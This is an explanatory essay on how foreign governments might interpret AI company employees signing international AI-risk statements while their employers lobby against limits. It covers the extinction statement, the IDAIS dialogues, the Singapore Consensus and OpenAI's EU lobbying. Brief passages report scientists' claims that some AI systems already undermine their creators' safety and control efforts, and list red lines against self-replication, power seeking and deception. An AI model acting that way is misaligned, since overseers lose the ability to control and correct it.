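# AI company employees who sign international risk statements while their employers lobby the other way

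## What a staff signature can tell a foreign government

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. TIME reported that Leo Gao, a member of technical staff at OpenAI, signed it at its launch. A month later, the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted four current OpenAI employees and nobody from the company's leadership among the signatories.

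Since 2023, employees of the frontier AI companies (firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models) have increasingly signed public statements asking for international limits on AI. Over the same period, their employers have often lobbied against binding rules or urged Washington to keep the United States ahead of China. A foreign ministry would like to know whether the companies could accept an international limit, because any serious one would need American consent, and the companies have a good deal of influence over that. It would also like to know whether the people closest to the technology have seen something that frightens them. A signature is much better evidence on the second question than on the first.

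### Who speaks for a company

Few people can speak for a US company with authority. The board of directors holds the legal power to run the business and delegates most of it to the chief executive, so outsiders can fairly treat the chief executive's public statements as the company's own. Shareholders elect the directors. A controlling shareholder can in practice set policy, but a small one has little say beyond that vote. Lobbyists don't make the company's decisions, but their requests are often a better guide to what it wants than the chief executive's speeches, because the company pays them to ask legislators for particular things. A researcher or engineer has none of this authority and can commit the company only within the limits of the job.

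An employee who signs "in a personal capacity" makes explicit that the signature does not speak for the employer. The signer lends a name and a professional reputation, and the employer's name appears beside it for identification. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI development (controlling how fast it advances, without necessarily stopping it). Its organizers noted above the signers' comments that these "do not necessarily represent any company's views". The notice is accurate, but people abroad take an interest in the list because of the employers' names.

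A senior leader's signature is hard to separate from the company's position, even with a disclaimer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, alongside hundreds of people with no say in company policy. A company endorsement removes the doubt, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed that statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck. None of the large American developers endorsed the superintelligence call. The institute's tally of signers includes six current employees of Anthropic and five of Google DeepMind, none of them in leadership, and nobody from Meta or xAI. The only chief executive in the tally is Peng Zhang of z.AI, a Chinese developer. It therefore gives an American official stronger evidence of z.AI's position than it gives a Chinese official of OpenAI's.

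OpenAI's own statements are a better guide to its position than a staff signature. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed along with the company in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It stops well short of a prohibition and describes it as "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Three readings

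A foreign observer who sees AI company staff warn of risks while their employers lobby the other way can interpret this in several ways, and each interpretation leaves evidence in what the observer writes and does.

On the *company reading*, the signature shows what the employer believes or would accept. Someone who reads it this way will write that OpenAI wants a halt, or that "the American AI companies" do, and will tend to leave out the signer's name. A government that held this view would approach the company as a likely ally in treaty talks, expect little resistance from industry once Washington joined them, and be surprised by the lobbying.

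The *dissent reading* treats the signature as disagreement with the employer. Writers who hold it name the signer, contrast them with the chief executive, and take the lobbying to be the company's real position. A government that agrees has reason to seek out the signers, for instance through track-two dialogue, which is unofficial talks between experts from different countries who have no authority to negotiate. It would value what the signers know but expect them to secure very little from their employers.

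On the *strategy reading*, the warnings and the lobbying serve one commercial or national plan. Some think that talk of danger advertises the power of the product, or that safety rules would burden smaller competitors. Others suspect a scheme to slow China down while American firms carry on. Observers who accept this reading mention the warnings and the lobbying together and discount the warnings. Their government asks the American side for steps it can verify, or continues its own programme, and concedes nothing in response to a petition.

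The strategy reading, that the employee and the company are coordinating, is the hardest of these to rule out because almost any conduct fits it. It can explain a company's opposition to the petition as a division of roles, and its endorsement as the plan becoming public. Only conduct that clearly damages the supposed plan is evidence against this reading, which is one reason the negative consequences of signing matter.

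Public reactions are an uncertain guide to how a foreign government interprets the signatures. A state newspaper that accuses American companies of acting strategically may have strategic reasons for saying so, and officials in the same capital may privately disagree. Many observers will say nothing about the signatures, and their silence is consistent with any interpretation or with not having noticed them.

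The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* says its purpose is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The organizers are counting individuals, and did not themselves suggest that a signature represents the position of the signer's company.

### How an employer can work against its staff's request

"Lobbying the other way" covers conduct of quite different weight.

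The clearest case is an employer that opposes the measure its staff request. If employees ask for mandatory licences and the company's lobbyists ask legislators to vote them down, a foreign government can mostly rule out that the signatures reflect the company's position. This holds only if the measure is the same one, which can be hard to tell, because staff statements tend to be a sentence or two, general enough for people with different politics to sign, whereas bills run to many pages. A company can fight a particular bill over its liability clause and still be willing to accept some other limit, and companies that would accept no limit have every reason to claim that they would.

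Other employers ask for policies that make the measure harder to achieve, without openly opposing it. They usually rely on race framing, the argument that policy should above all keep the United States ahead of China in AI. A company that uses this argument to win faster permits for data centres has taken no position on a treaty, but it has made one more awkward for an American president to sign and given Beijing a reason to doubt that the United States would keep to it. A sincere company might still do this if it believes that staying in front is the safest course until every country accepts limits. The conduct is therefore weaker evidence than open opposition that the company would reject limits, though it may damage the prospects of a treaty just as much.

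A company or its executives can also fund campaigns against the measure or against politicians who support it, often through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Spending is better evidence than speech because the money can't be recovered, but the observer still has to check whose money it is. A gift from an executive's private fortune, much like an employee's signature, shows the giver's own preference. It is a guide to company policy only to the extent that the giver has power over the company.

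### Cheap talk and costly signals

Governments have always had to guess at the intentions of people with a motive to mislead them, and political scientists have a theory of how they do it. Robert Jervis developed much of its basis in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that Jervis separated signals of intention that an actor can send "on the cheap" from indices, which are too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Scholars now usually distinguish cheap talk, which costs the speaker the same whether or not they mean it, from costly signals, which someone who did not mean them would find too costly to send.

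*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can send a costly signal. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they commit themselves in public, so that domestic audiences will punish them if they back down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these definitions depend on whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and on whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Two of the four possible combinations had no name. Quek called them installment costs, which fall due later whatever the sender does, and reducible costs, which the sender bears at once but can recover by following through. A foreign nuclear base combines two kinds, since building it is a sunk cost and running it adds installment costs for years.

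*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four mechanisms to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender backs down or fails to follow through. Its examples include public commitments to test models, large investments in testing facilities, and accounting tools for the chips in data centres. A company that wanted to convince Beijing that it could accept limits could use measures like these, all of which would be more convincing than its employees' signatures.

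By that definition, a staff signature hardly counts as a costly signal, because the signer makes no promise they could later back down from. A signature is closer to testimony, which can be judged by whether an insincere person would bother to give it. Some signers risk their standing with managers and colleagues, and perhaps their careers. Others work among people who admire them for signing, so they may lose nothing or even benefit.

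Signaling theory was built for a single sender who chooses the signal, bears the consequences of sending it and has intentions that the receiver wants to know. With a staff signature, the employee chooses to sign and bears any consequences, while the government wants to know the company's intentions. Signing at personal risk can be evidence of the employee's sincerity but not the company's, because the company has given up nothing and can let its staff sign without changing anything it does. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this weakness "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal successfully without performing the action that goes with it.

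Quek's experiments give a reason to doubt that small costs make a signal much more credible. Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs improved credibility when they were high, but when they were low the signal did no better than a free one. Only reducible costs improved credibility even when low. The experiments concerned signals between states, so the result may not carry over to petitions. If it does, an employee who risks only an uncomfortable conversation with a manager will persuade a foreign reader about as well as one who risks nothing.

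A resignation is a different kind of evidence from a signature. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague agreed in public. The researcher gave up a job at one of the leading companies, while the colleague lost some goodwill at most. The theory therefore implies that a foreign reader should put more weight on the researcher's statement, although the two say much the same thing. A resignation over risk is also hard to explain as part of a commercial plan, because the company loses a researcher and gets bad publicity.

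The risk of speaking out can also change over time. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons the two sides dispute. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that communications about the firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, an OpenAI employee who signs a critical statement after that month takes a larger risk than one who signed before it, and the later signature is stronger evidence of conviction. An employer that tolerates dissent deserves a little credit, but its employees risk less by signing, so their signatures give a foreign government weaker evidence of conviction.

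### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, makes the difference between the firm and the risk easier to see. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose an official in a foreign ministry gives a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that a certain AI company would accept binding international limits. Then an employee of the company signs a call for such limits. The official has to ask how likely that was on either supposition. A company with thousands of employees will nearly always contain someone willing to sign, so the official settles on 0.9 if the company would accept limits and 0.8 if it would not. The revised probability is

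(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

The signature has moved the official's estimate by about three percentage points. The official then learns that the company lobbies against limits, which seems unlikely for a company that would accept them (0.2) and likely for one that would not (0.7). Multiplying by these probabilities gives 0.054 / 0.446, or about a 0.12 probability that the company would accept limits.

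The official also gives a starting probability of 0.30 to another hypothesis, that people inside the company have evidence of serious risk. The relevant observation is now that a particular well-placed researcher, not just somebody at the company, signed a call that runs against the employer's interest. The official gives that observation a probability of 0.5 if the evidence exists and 0.1 if it does not, so the estimate rises to 0.15 / 0.22, or about 0.68.

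| Hypothesis | Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company would accept binding limits | An employee signs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| The company would accept binding limits | The company also lobbies against limits | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Insiders have evidence of serious risk | A well-placed researcher signs against the employer's interest | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

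So one signature can be weak evidence about the firm but strong evidence about the risk. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities in each row. Where the ratio is close to one, as in the first row, the observation provides almost no evidence, even if it makes a striking headline.

The result for risk is more fragile than the table suggests, because it assumes the official had a particular researcher in mind beforehand. Foreign observers usually hear of a researcher because that researcher signed. Suppose the company has fifty well-placed researchers who decide independently, each with a 0.1 probability of signing even without special evidence. The chance that at least one signs is then over 99 percent, so learning that one has signed leaves the official's estimate at 0.30. The official would have to look at the count. On these figures, about five of the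 fifty would sign without the evidence and about twenty-five with it, so a handful of names ought to be mildly reassuring, though even that goes too far because people also decline to sign for reasons unrelated to the danger. Some researchers who fear superintelligence think that a ban has no political chance, or that a public stand would reduce their influence inside the company.

The observations are also not independent, although the multiplication in the second row assumes they are. Employees may sign because their employer lobbies against limits, and a company may tolerate petitions because it expects its lobbyists to win. The signers also talk to each other and share friends and reading, so ten signatures are weaker evidence than ten separate judgments. This makes little practical difference to the question about the company. If the official considers only the lobbying, the estimate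 falls from 0.30 to about 0.11, compared with 0.12 when the signature is included.

A company's willingness to accept limits may change after its staff sign a statement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It warns that signaling models usually assume the sender has a fixed "type", whereas real decision-makers leave office or change their minds, especially when great power comes within reach. The warning also applies to companies, since one that would accept limits in 2026 might not do so a year later if it had a decisive lead.

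The largest weakness is that the official has to guess the probabilities, and those guesses depend on existing beliefs about how American companies work. Suppose a second official assumes that no employee of an important company signs a political statement without permission. This official still thinks a signature is likely (0.9) if the company would accept limits, but very unlikely (0.1) if it would not. The signature that moved the first official's estimate that the company would accept limits to 0.33 moves the second's to about 0.79. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. According to Snyder's summary, the central message of Jervis's later work on perception is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, and in this example their expectations account for nearly all of the difference between the two estimates.

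Patell and Guest point out that adversaries could believe the US government and AI companies have close links where few exist. They cite research on how Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought. The analysts repeatedly connected the company's capabilities with the power of the American state.

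## 2023 to 2025: the extinction statement and declarations with Chinese scientists

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement and invited experts and public figures to sign it. Its signers agree that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The first names on the list are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

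The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, even as discussion of AI's other dangers grew. The Center kept the statement short to make this easier. Like the Future of Life Institute two years later, it also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried, so that each expert would know that the others knew.

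The extinction statement is a single sentence that doesn't specify who should act or how, so a signature reveals little about what the signer wants done. Someone who wanted a treaty could sign it, and so could someone who wanted a larger research budget and no new laws. The signatures give a foreign ministry almost no help in working out which limits OpenAI would accept.

### Counting the signers

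Anyone could apply to sign through a web form, so the list went on growing after May 2023. These are the numbers by employer as the list stood in October 2024:

| Employer | Chief executive | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 28 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 14 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 63 |
| Meta | Did not sign | 2 |

The count includes people who also held university posts. It leaves out Google employees outside DeepMind, two co-founders of xAI, and Adam D'Angelo, who signed as a member of OpenAI's board.

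Many of the "other employees" held senior positions. OpenAI's 28 included its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Anthropic's 14 included its president and four other co-founders. The OpenAI signers also included a member of the go-to-market staff, which sells the product.

Because the chief executives also signed the extinction statement, outsiders could not tell the staff's views from the company's. An OpenAI researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with Altman. The researcher might have been frightened of AI or might have signed because everyone else on the team had, and the list did not show which. Daniel Kokotajlo, then on OpenAI's policy staff, signed too. He resigned in 2024 and became one of the company's best-known critics, but a reader in Beijing could not have learned from the list that he and Altman wanted different things.

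In 2023 it was therefore natural to read the signatures of chief executives as their companies' position, since a chief executive can speak for a company. But the statement was only one sentence, and a reader could conclude from it that OpenAI's leadership was willing to call extinction a serious risk, not that it was willing to accept inspections. Hassabis's signature is weaker evidence of Alphabet's position, because he runs a subsidiary and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not sign.

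The executives' signatures also made their employees' signatures weaker evidence about the danger itself. In May 2023 the researchers at these three companies were agreeing with their employers, so more of them would have signed regardless of what they had seen at work. Meta's chief executive did not sign, so the signatures of its two employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, are better evidence of personal conviction but no evidence of Meta's position.

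### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspected the executives of seeking regulation that would work to their own advantage. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting this, which is known as regulatory capture. The argument is that fear of extinction would lead governments to license large models, and that licences would burden start-ups, and developers who release their models for anyone to use, more than companies with lawyers and contacts in government. Hassabis publicly disagreed. Meta also had an interest in the outcome, because it gave its best models away at the time and stood to lose more from licensing than its rivals did.

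Defenders of the statement can point out that most signers were academics, and a professor of philosophy or a retired computer scientist gains nothing from a licensing regime. Their signatures are good evidence that a person could sign without a commercial motive, but the executives who signed might still have had one. The statement proposed no rules, but that doesn't rule out a commercial motive either, since a company that hoped to help write the rules would be happy to leave them open. OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied for lighter obligations in the European Union's AI Act. This counts against the theory that it wanted heavy regulation to crush competitors, though it is compatible with wanting regulation of its own design.

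The charge is weakest against ordinary staff. Many held a financial stake in their employers, but one engineer's signature could hardly change the value of that stake.

Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that some people in AI policy regard speculative catastrophes as a distraction from present harms, such as biased sentencing algorithms and the use of AI to choose targets for weapons. This objection does not depend on doubting the signers' sincerity.

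### The statement's reception in China

The best-known signers of the extinction statement from mainland China were Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu and now a dean at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University also signed, as did Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization. Two signers worked for Chinese technology companies, Hongwei Qin at SenseTime and Hongyi Zhang at ByteDance. No chief executive of a Chinese developer signed, although the heads of the main American laboratories did.

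In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude that the statement helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. They credit the inclusion of prominent Chinese figures in the statement and at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They add that safety remained secondary to economic growth.

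They reconstruct the sequence of events from dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media and Communist Party documents. A few Chinese scientists were already worried in the late 2010s. After the May 2023 signatures, China attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, which refers to possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the same summit, and some of China's leading AI thinkers began to want a counterpart. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, followed in February 2025.

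This is good evidence for the order of events and the network of people behind them, but weaker evidence that the statement caused anything, because the study discusses the statement and Bletchley together and does not try to separate their effects. Sheehan also gives ChatGPT much of the credit for bringing the subject into the open, and notes that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology had asked for AI to remain under human control as early as September 2021. The study profiles four people as notable builders of the new association: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zeng, the only one of the four who signed the extinction statement.

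The effect that Singer and colleagues describe also depended on the Chinese signatories, so it is not evidence that Chinese officials cared what OpenAI's staff thought. According to Sheehan, company executives often dominate the American debate on AI policy, whereas in China academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and tend to have more say than business leaders. Chinese officials may well have found the dean from Tsinghua more persuasive than Altman for that reason.

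### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Five months after the extinction statement, Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The series began regular meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, who also wrote joint texts longer than the extinction statement. Yao was a valuable partner because he is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

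The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The resulting statement, IDAIS (2023), asks for much more than the extinction statement did. Its signers called for mandatory registration of advanced models, third-party audits and procedures for shutting down unsafe systems immediately. They also wanted developers and governments to spend more on safety research.

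IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists each signatory's affiliation. Nobody signed at Ditchley as an employee of an American frontier company. The one doubtful case is Roger Grosse, who is listed there as a professor at the University of Toronto but appears on the Center for AI Safety's list under both Toronto and Anthropic. Even if he was working for Anthropic that October, a Chinese reader of the declaration would not have known it.

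In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and agreed on red lines, meaning things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* lists them as autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with developing weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. To enforce these red lines, the signers wanted governments to register training runs above a certain size and scientists to develop tests that would show when a system was close to crossing one. They also proposed that more than a third of spending on AI research and development go to safety.

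Again no employee of an American frontier company signed, but Chinese companies were represented. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now z.AI), signed the red lines, as did Hang Li, ByteDance's head of research. Zhang later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence as well. Two months after the Beijing meeting, Sheehan reports, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that developers made at a summit in Seoul. Zhang's signature was consistent with what his company did next, at least on voluntary promises. As chief executive, he was in a position to make the company act on it, unlike a researcher.

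The Beijing signers also met senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to the organizers, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The meeting was a courteous occasion, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to any action.

In Venice in September 2024, the participants called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed that states cooperate on it despite their other disagreements. They called for international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. They also said developers should have to give stronger assurance that their systems were safe. Research on verification would let outsiders check what developers and governments claimed, so governments would have less need to guess whether others meant their promises.

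The Venice list contains the first current employee of an American frontier company, Sam Bowman, a member of technical staff at Anthropic and an associate professor at New York University. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the same text. Bowman signed again in July 2025 at the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also signed in Shanghai, as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rather than an employee.

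The Shanghai statement is the most specific about the danger. Its signers said that some existing AI systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. They wanted governments to require rigorous testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and an international body to coordinate red lines that outsiders could verify. They also asked for research on systems designed to be safe from the start. A fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

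One identifiable employee of an American frontier company signed statements from the four dialogues up to 2025, and did so twice. More than a hundred such employees had signed the extinction statement. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because anyone could sign the extinction statement online, while the dialogues each had about 20 to 30 signatories, mostly academics and governance experts. The organizers may have invited few company researchers, or the companies may have discouraged them from going, but no public evidence settles which.

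Whatever the reason for the absence, it limits what Chinese officials could have learned from the signatures. The dialogues put detailed requests for registration, audits and red lines before senior Chinese officials, but very few of the signers worked for American AI companies. No OpenAI researchers signed, so officials could not tell from the lists whether any of them would support such measures. Bowman's two signatures are evidence that one well-placed researcher would, and that Anthropic let him say so twice. Two signatures are a little more informative about Anthropic than one would be, since the company had ten months after Venice to object.

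### The Singapore Consensus

Company researchers were easier to find at an April 2025 conference in Singapore, which brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) set out what they agreed scientists should study: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems people can trust, and controlling them after release. A planning committee that included Bengio, Russell, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang wrote a draft and revised it after comments from the participants.

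The contributors include four people from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic and Meta. All took part "in their individual capacities", wording that matches the disclaimers on staff petitions.

The company employees who contributed were not being asked to support any restriction on their employers. Tegmark and colleagues confine the document to technical research and exclude AI policy. They concentrate on areas of mutual interest, where a developer gains by sharing knowledge even with a rival, and compare this to Boeing and Airbus's cooperation on aviation safety. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write more explicitly that agreeing on where research should go, and sharing much of the result, serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That is a good reason to cooperate,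 but it also makes a contributor's name very weak evidence that their employer would accept limits, because a company that intended to fight every limit could still send someone.

Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group joined the Americans in the 2026 edition. The table counts people identified in each document as current employees of American frontier companies or as members of Chinese companies that develop AI models. It leaves out Microsoft, advisers such as Hendrycks, and the Chinese security firm RealAI.

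| Document | American frontier companies | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 0 | 2 |
| Venice, 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore, 2025 | 8 | 0 |
| Singapore, 2026 | 5 | 4 |

Many researchers from American companies appear on the documents that place no demands on their employers, but very few appear on those that call for binding rules. The companies may have kept their employees away from the more demanding documents, or the difference may reflect who organized them. Singapore's government wanted developers to take part, while the dialogues were a project of academics and a nonprofit that refused the laboratories' money. Six documents are too few to separate these explanations.

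Some people on these lists also changed employers between documents, so a record of their views sorted by employer would have gone out of date. Adam Kalai signed the extinction statement as a Microsoft researcher and contributed to the first Singapore Consensus as an OpenAI employee. Katherine Lee signed the extinction statement while at Google DeepMind and worked on the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus while at OpenAI.

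### The talks in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva twice, in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays the report, describes the company participants as scientists and policy experts and says that governments had been informed. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). DailyAI, also summarizing the Financial Times report, adds that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent and that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part.

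The Geneva talks were track-two, so nobody present could negotiate for a government. The participants reportedly came as representatives of their companies, which must at least have approved of the trip, but they published no text that outsiders could hold them to. People who sign a declaration, by contrast, take a public position on a known text, usually without their employer's authority.

Attendance is therefore better evidence that a company wants a channel to China than of what it would agree to. A company might send people because it hoped for an international agreement, or only to find out how advanced the Chinese laboratories were or to be well informed if governments began to negotiate. The secrecy fits either motive, because public contact with Chinese state institutions could have embarrassed the companies in Washington, and privacy lets people discuss doubts that they would never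 put in a declaration.

The Chinese participants learned more than outsiders did because they could ask an OpenAI representative what the company would accept, watch the reaction, and ask again three months later. If anyone in Beijing formed a well-founded view of the American companies in 2023, it probably came from those meetings rather than from a list of signatures. The second Geneva meeting took place in the same month as the Ditchley dialogue, whose public declaration lists no one from OpenAI or identified with Anthropic.

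### How Americans read Chinese scientists

American lobbying gives Chinese readers a reason to doubt the American signatures, and American readers have a similar problem with Chinese warnings. When a professor at Tsinghua warns of catastrophe, they have to decide whether the professor is expressing a personal view or speaking for the state. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence research institute in Washington, told a congressional hearing he suspected that China was having no parallel conversation about the risks. He was more worried that the United States was "not going to go fast enough". Here, doubt about Chinese sincerity supports the view that the two countries are in a race.

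Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article that quotes the testimony, calls the assumption behind it "quite silly". The article concedes that Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party and that a prominent one may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet settled on a position, and what they say then is some guide to what they think. Most of the remarks it examines were in Chinese, often in speeches to domestic audiences, and were not promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to have been part of a campaign to deceive foreigners.

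The joint declarations are weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists believe than their speeches are, because the declarations were published in English as well as Chinese and were meant for foreign governments to read. An American sceptic can dismiss Yao's signature at Venice as diplomacy more easily than a warning he gave at a conference in Shanghai. Singer and colleagues quote one such warning from 2024, in which Yao said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

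Logogram discusses Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who signed a 2023 Future of Life Institute letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Huang later said that the answer to a sharper spear was a stronger shield, which is closer to an argument against pausing, and the academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen has done more to support such statements with research, since Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is among China's most active in AI safety. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has warned about unreliable AI for years and is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security technology. Zhang's position invites the same suspicion of self-interest that LeCun directed at the American executives.

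An engineer at OpenAI can sign a petition without any link to the company's lobbyists. Xue, however, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu was a career diplomat, so their names carry some official weight even when they speak for themselves. This makes them more useful as a channel to the Chinese government, but it also makes their views harder to treat as independent. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, avoids part of this difficulty in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by quoting officials. One of them, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, warned the World Economic Forum in January 2025 about reckless competition in AI. Ding speaks for the state, but a state can have tactical reasons to sound cautious. Sheehan argues that China had a strong incentive to sign the Bletchley Declaration to keep its place in international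 talks, whether or not its leaders were worried.

The scientists' language has sometimes turned up in later documents by other people, which is a better test of their influence. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a framework for AI safety, and researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a state laboratory, wrote a commentary on it for a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that they quoted warnings from Hinton and from the Venice dialogue. They were citing scientists, and Bowman was the only employee of an American frontier company on the Venice list, so they had little reason to see the declaration as a message from the American industry.

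## 2023 to 2025: company lobbying and staff letters on legislation

Legislation is better evidence than a declaration for judging whether a company and its staff disagree, because employer and employees can both take a position on the same text. The clearest conflict between them came in 2024, over the California bill SB 1047. By then OpenAI had been lobbying on a much larger law, the European Union's AI Act, for two years.

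### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on AI systems it classes as high risk. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels and told them they were worried that the law would class general-purpose systems, which people can use for almost anything, as high risk. That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. TIME obtained the paper through freedom of information requests, and Perrigo (2023) published its contents in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

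OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, and said that labelling the output would be enough. It wanted to be able to update models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. It also asked for exceptions to the strictest duties in education and employment, for uses such as drafting exam questions for a teacher or writing job descriptions.

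The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. Parliament did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it left out the amendment on human-like output. It also added an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted for systems that only assist human decisions, and put powerful models in a separate category with fewer requirements, which OpenAI supported. Microsoft and Google had pressed for much the same outcome, so OpenAI's white paper may have made little difference on its own.

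The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, was stricter. It still does not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default, so OpenAI avoided the binding duties that come with that label. But OpenAI and other developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

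Perrigo contrasted the white paper with Sam Altman's public calls for regulation. In May 2023 Altman had told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful systems and be able to revoke those licences. The white paper was written eight months before that testimony and two months before ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI could have changed its position in between. But Altman's other statements that May suggest any change was incomplete. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the warning.

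The extinction statement proposed no rules, so none of this contradicts it, but the seven pages of requests are a far better guide to which rules OpenAI would accept.

### Exit contracts and the "Right to Warn" letter

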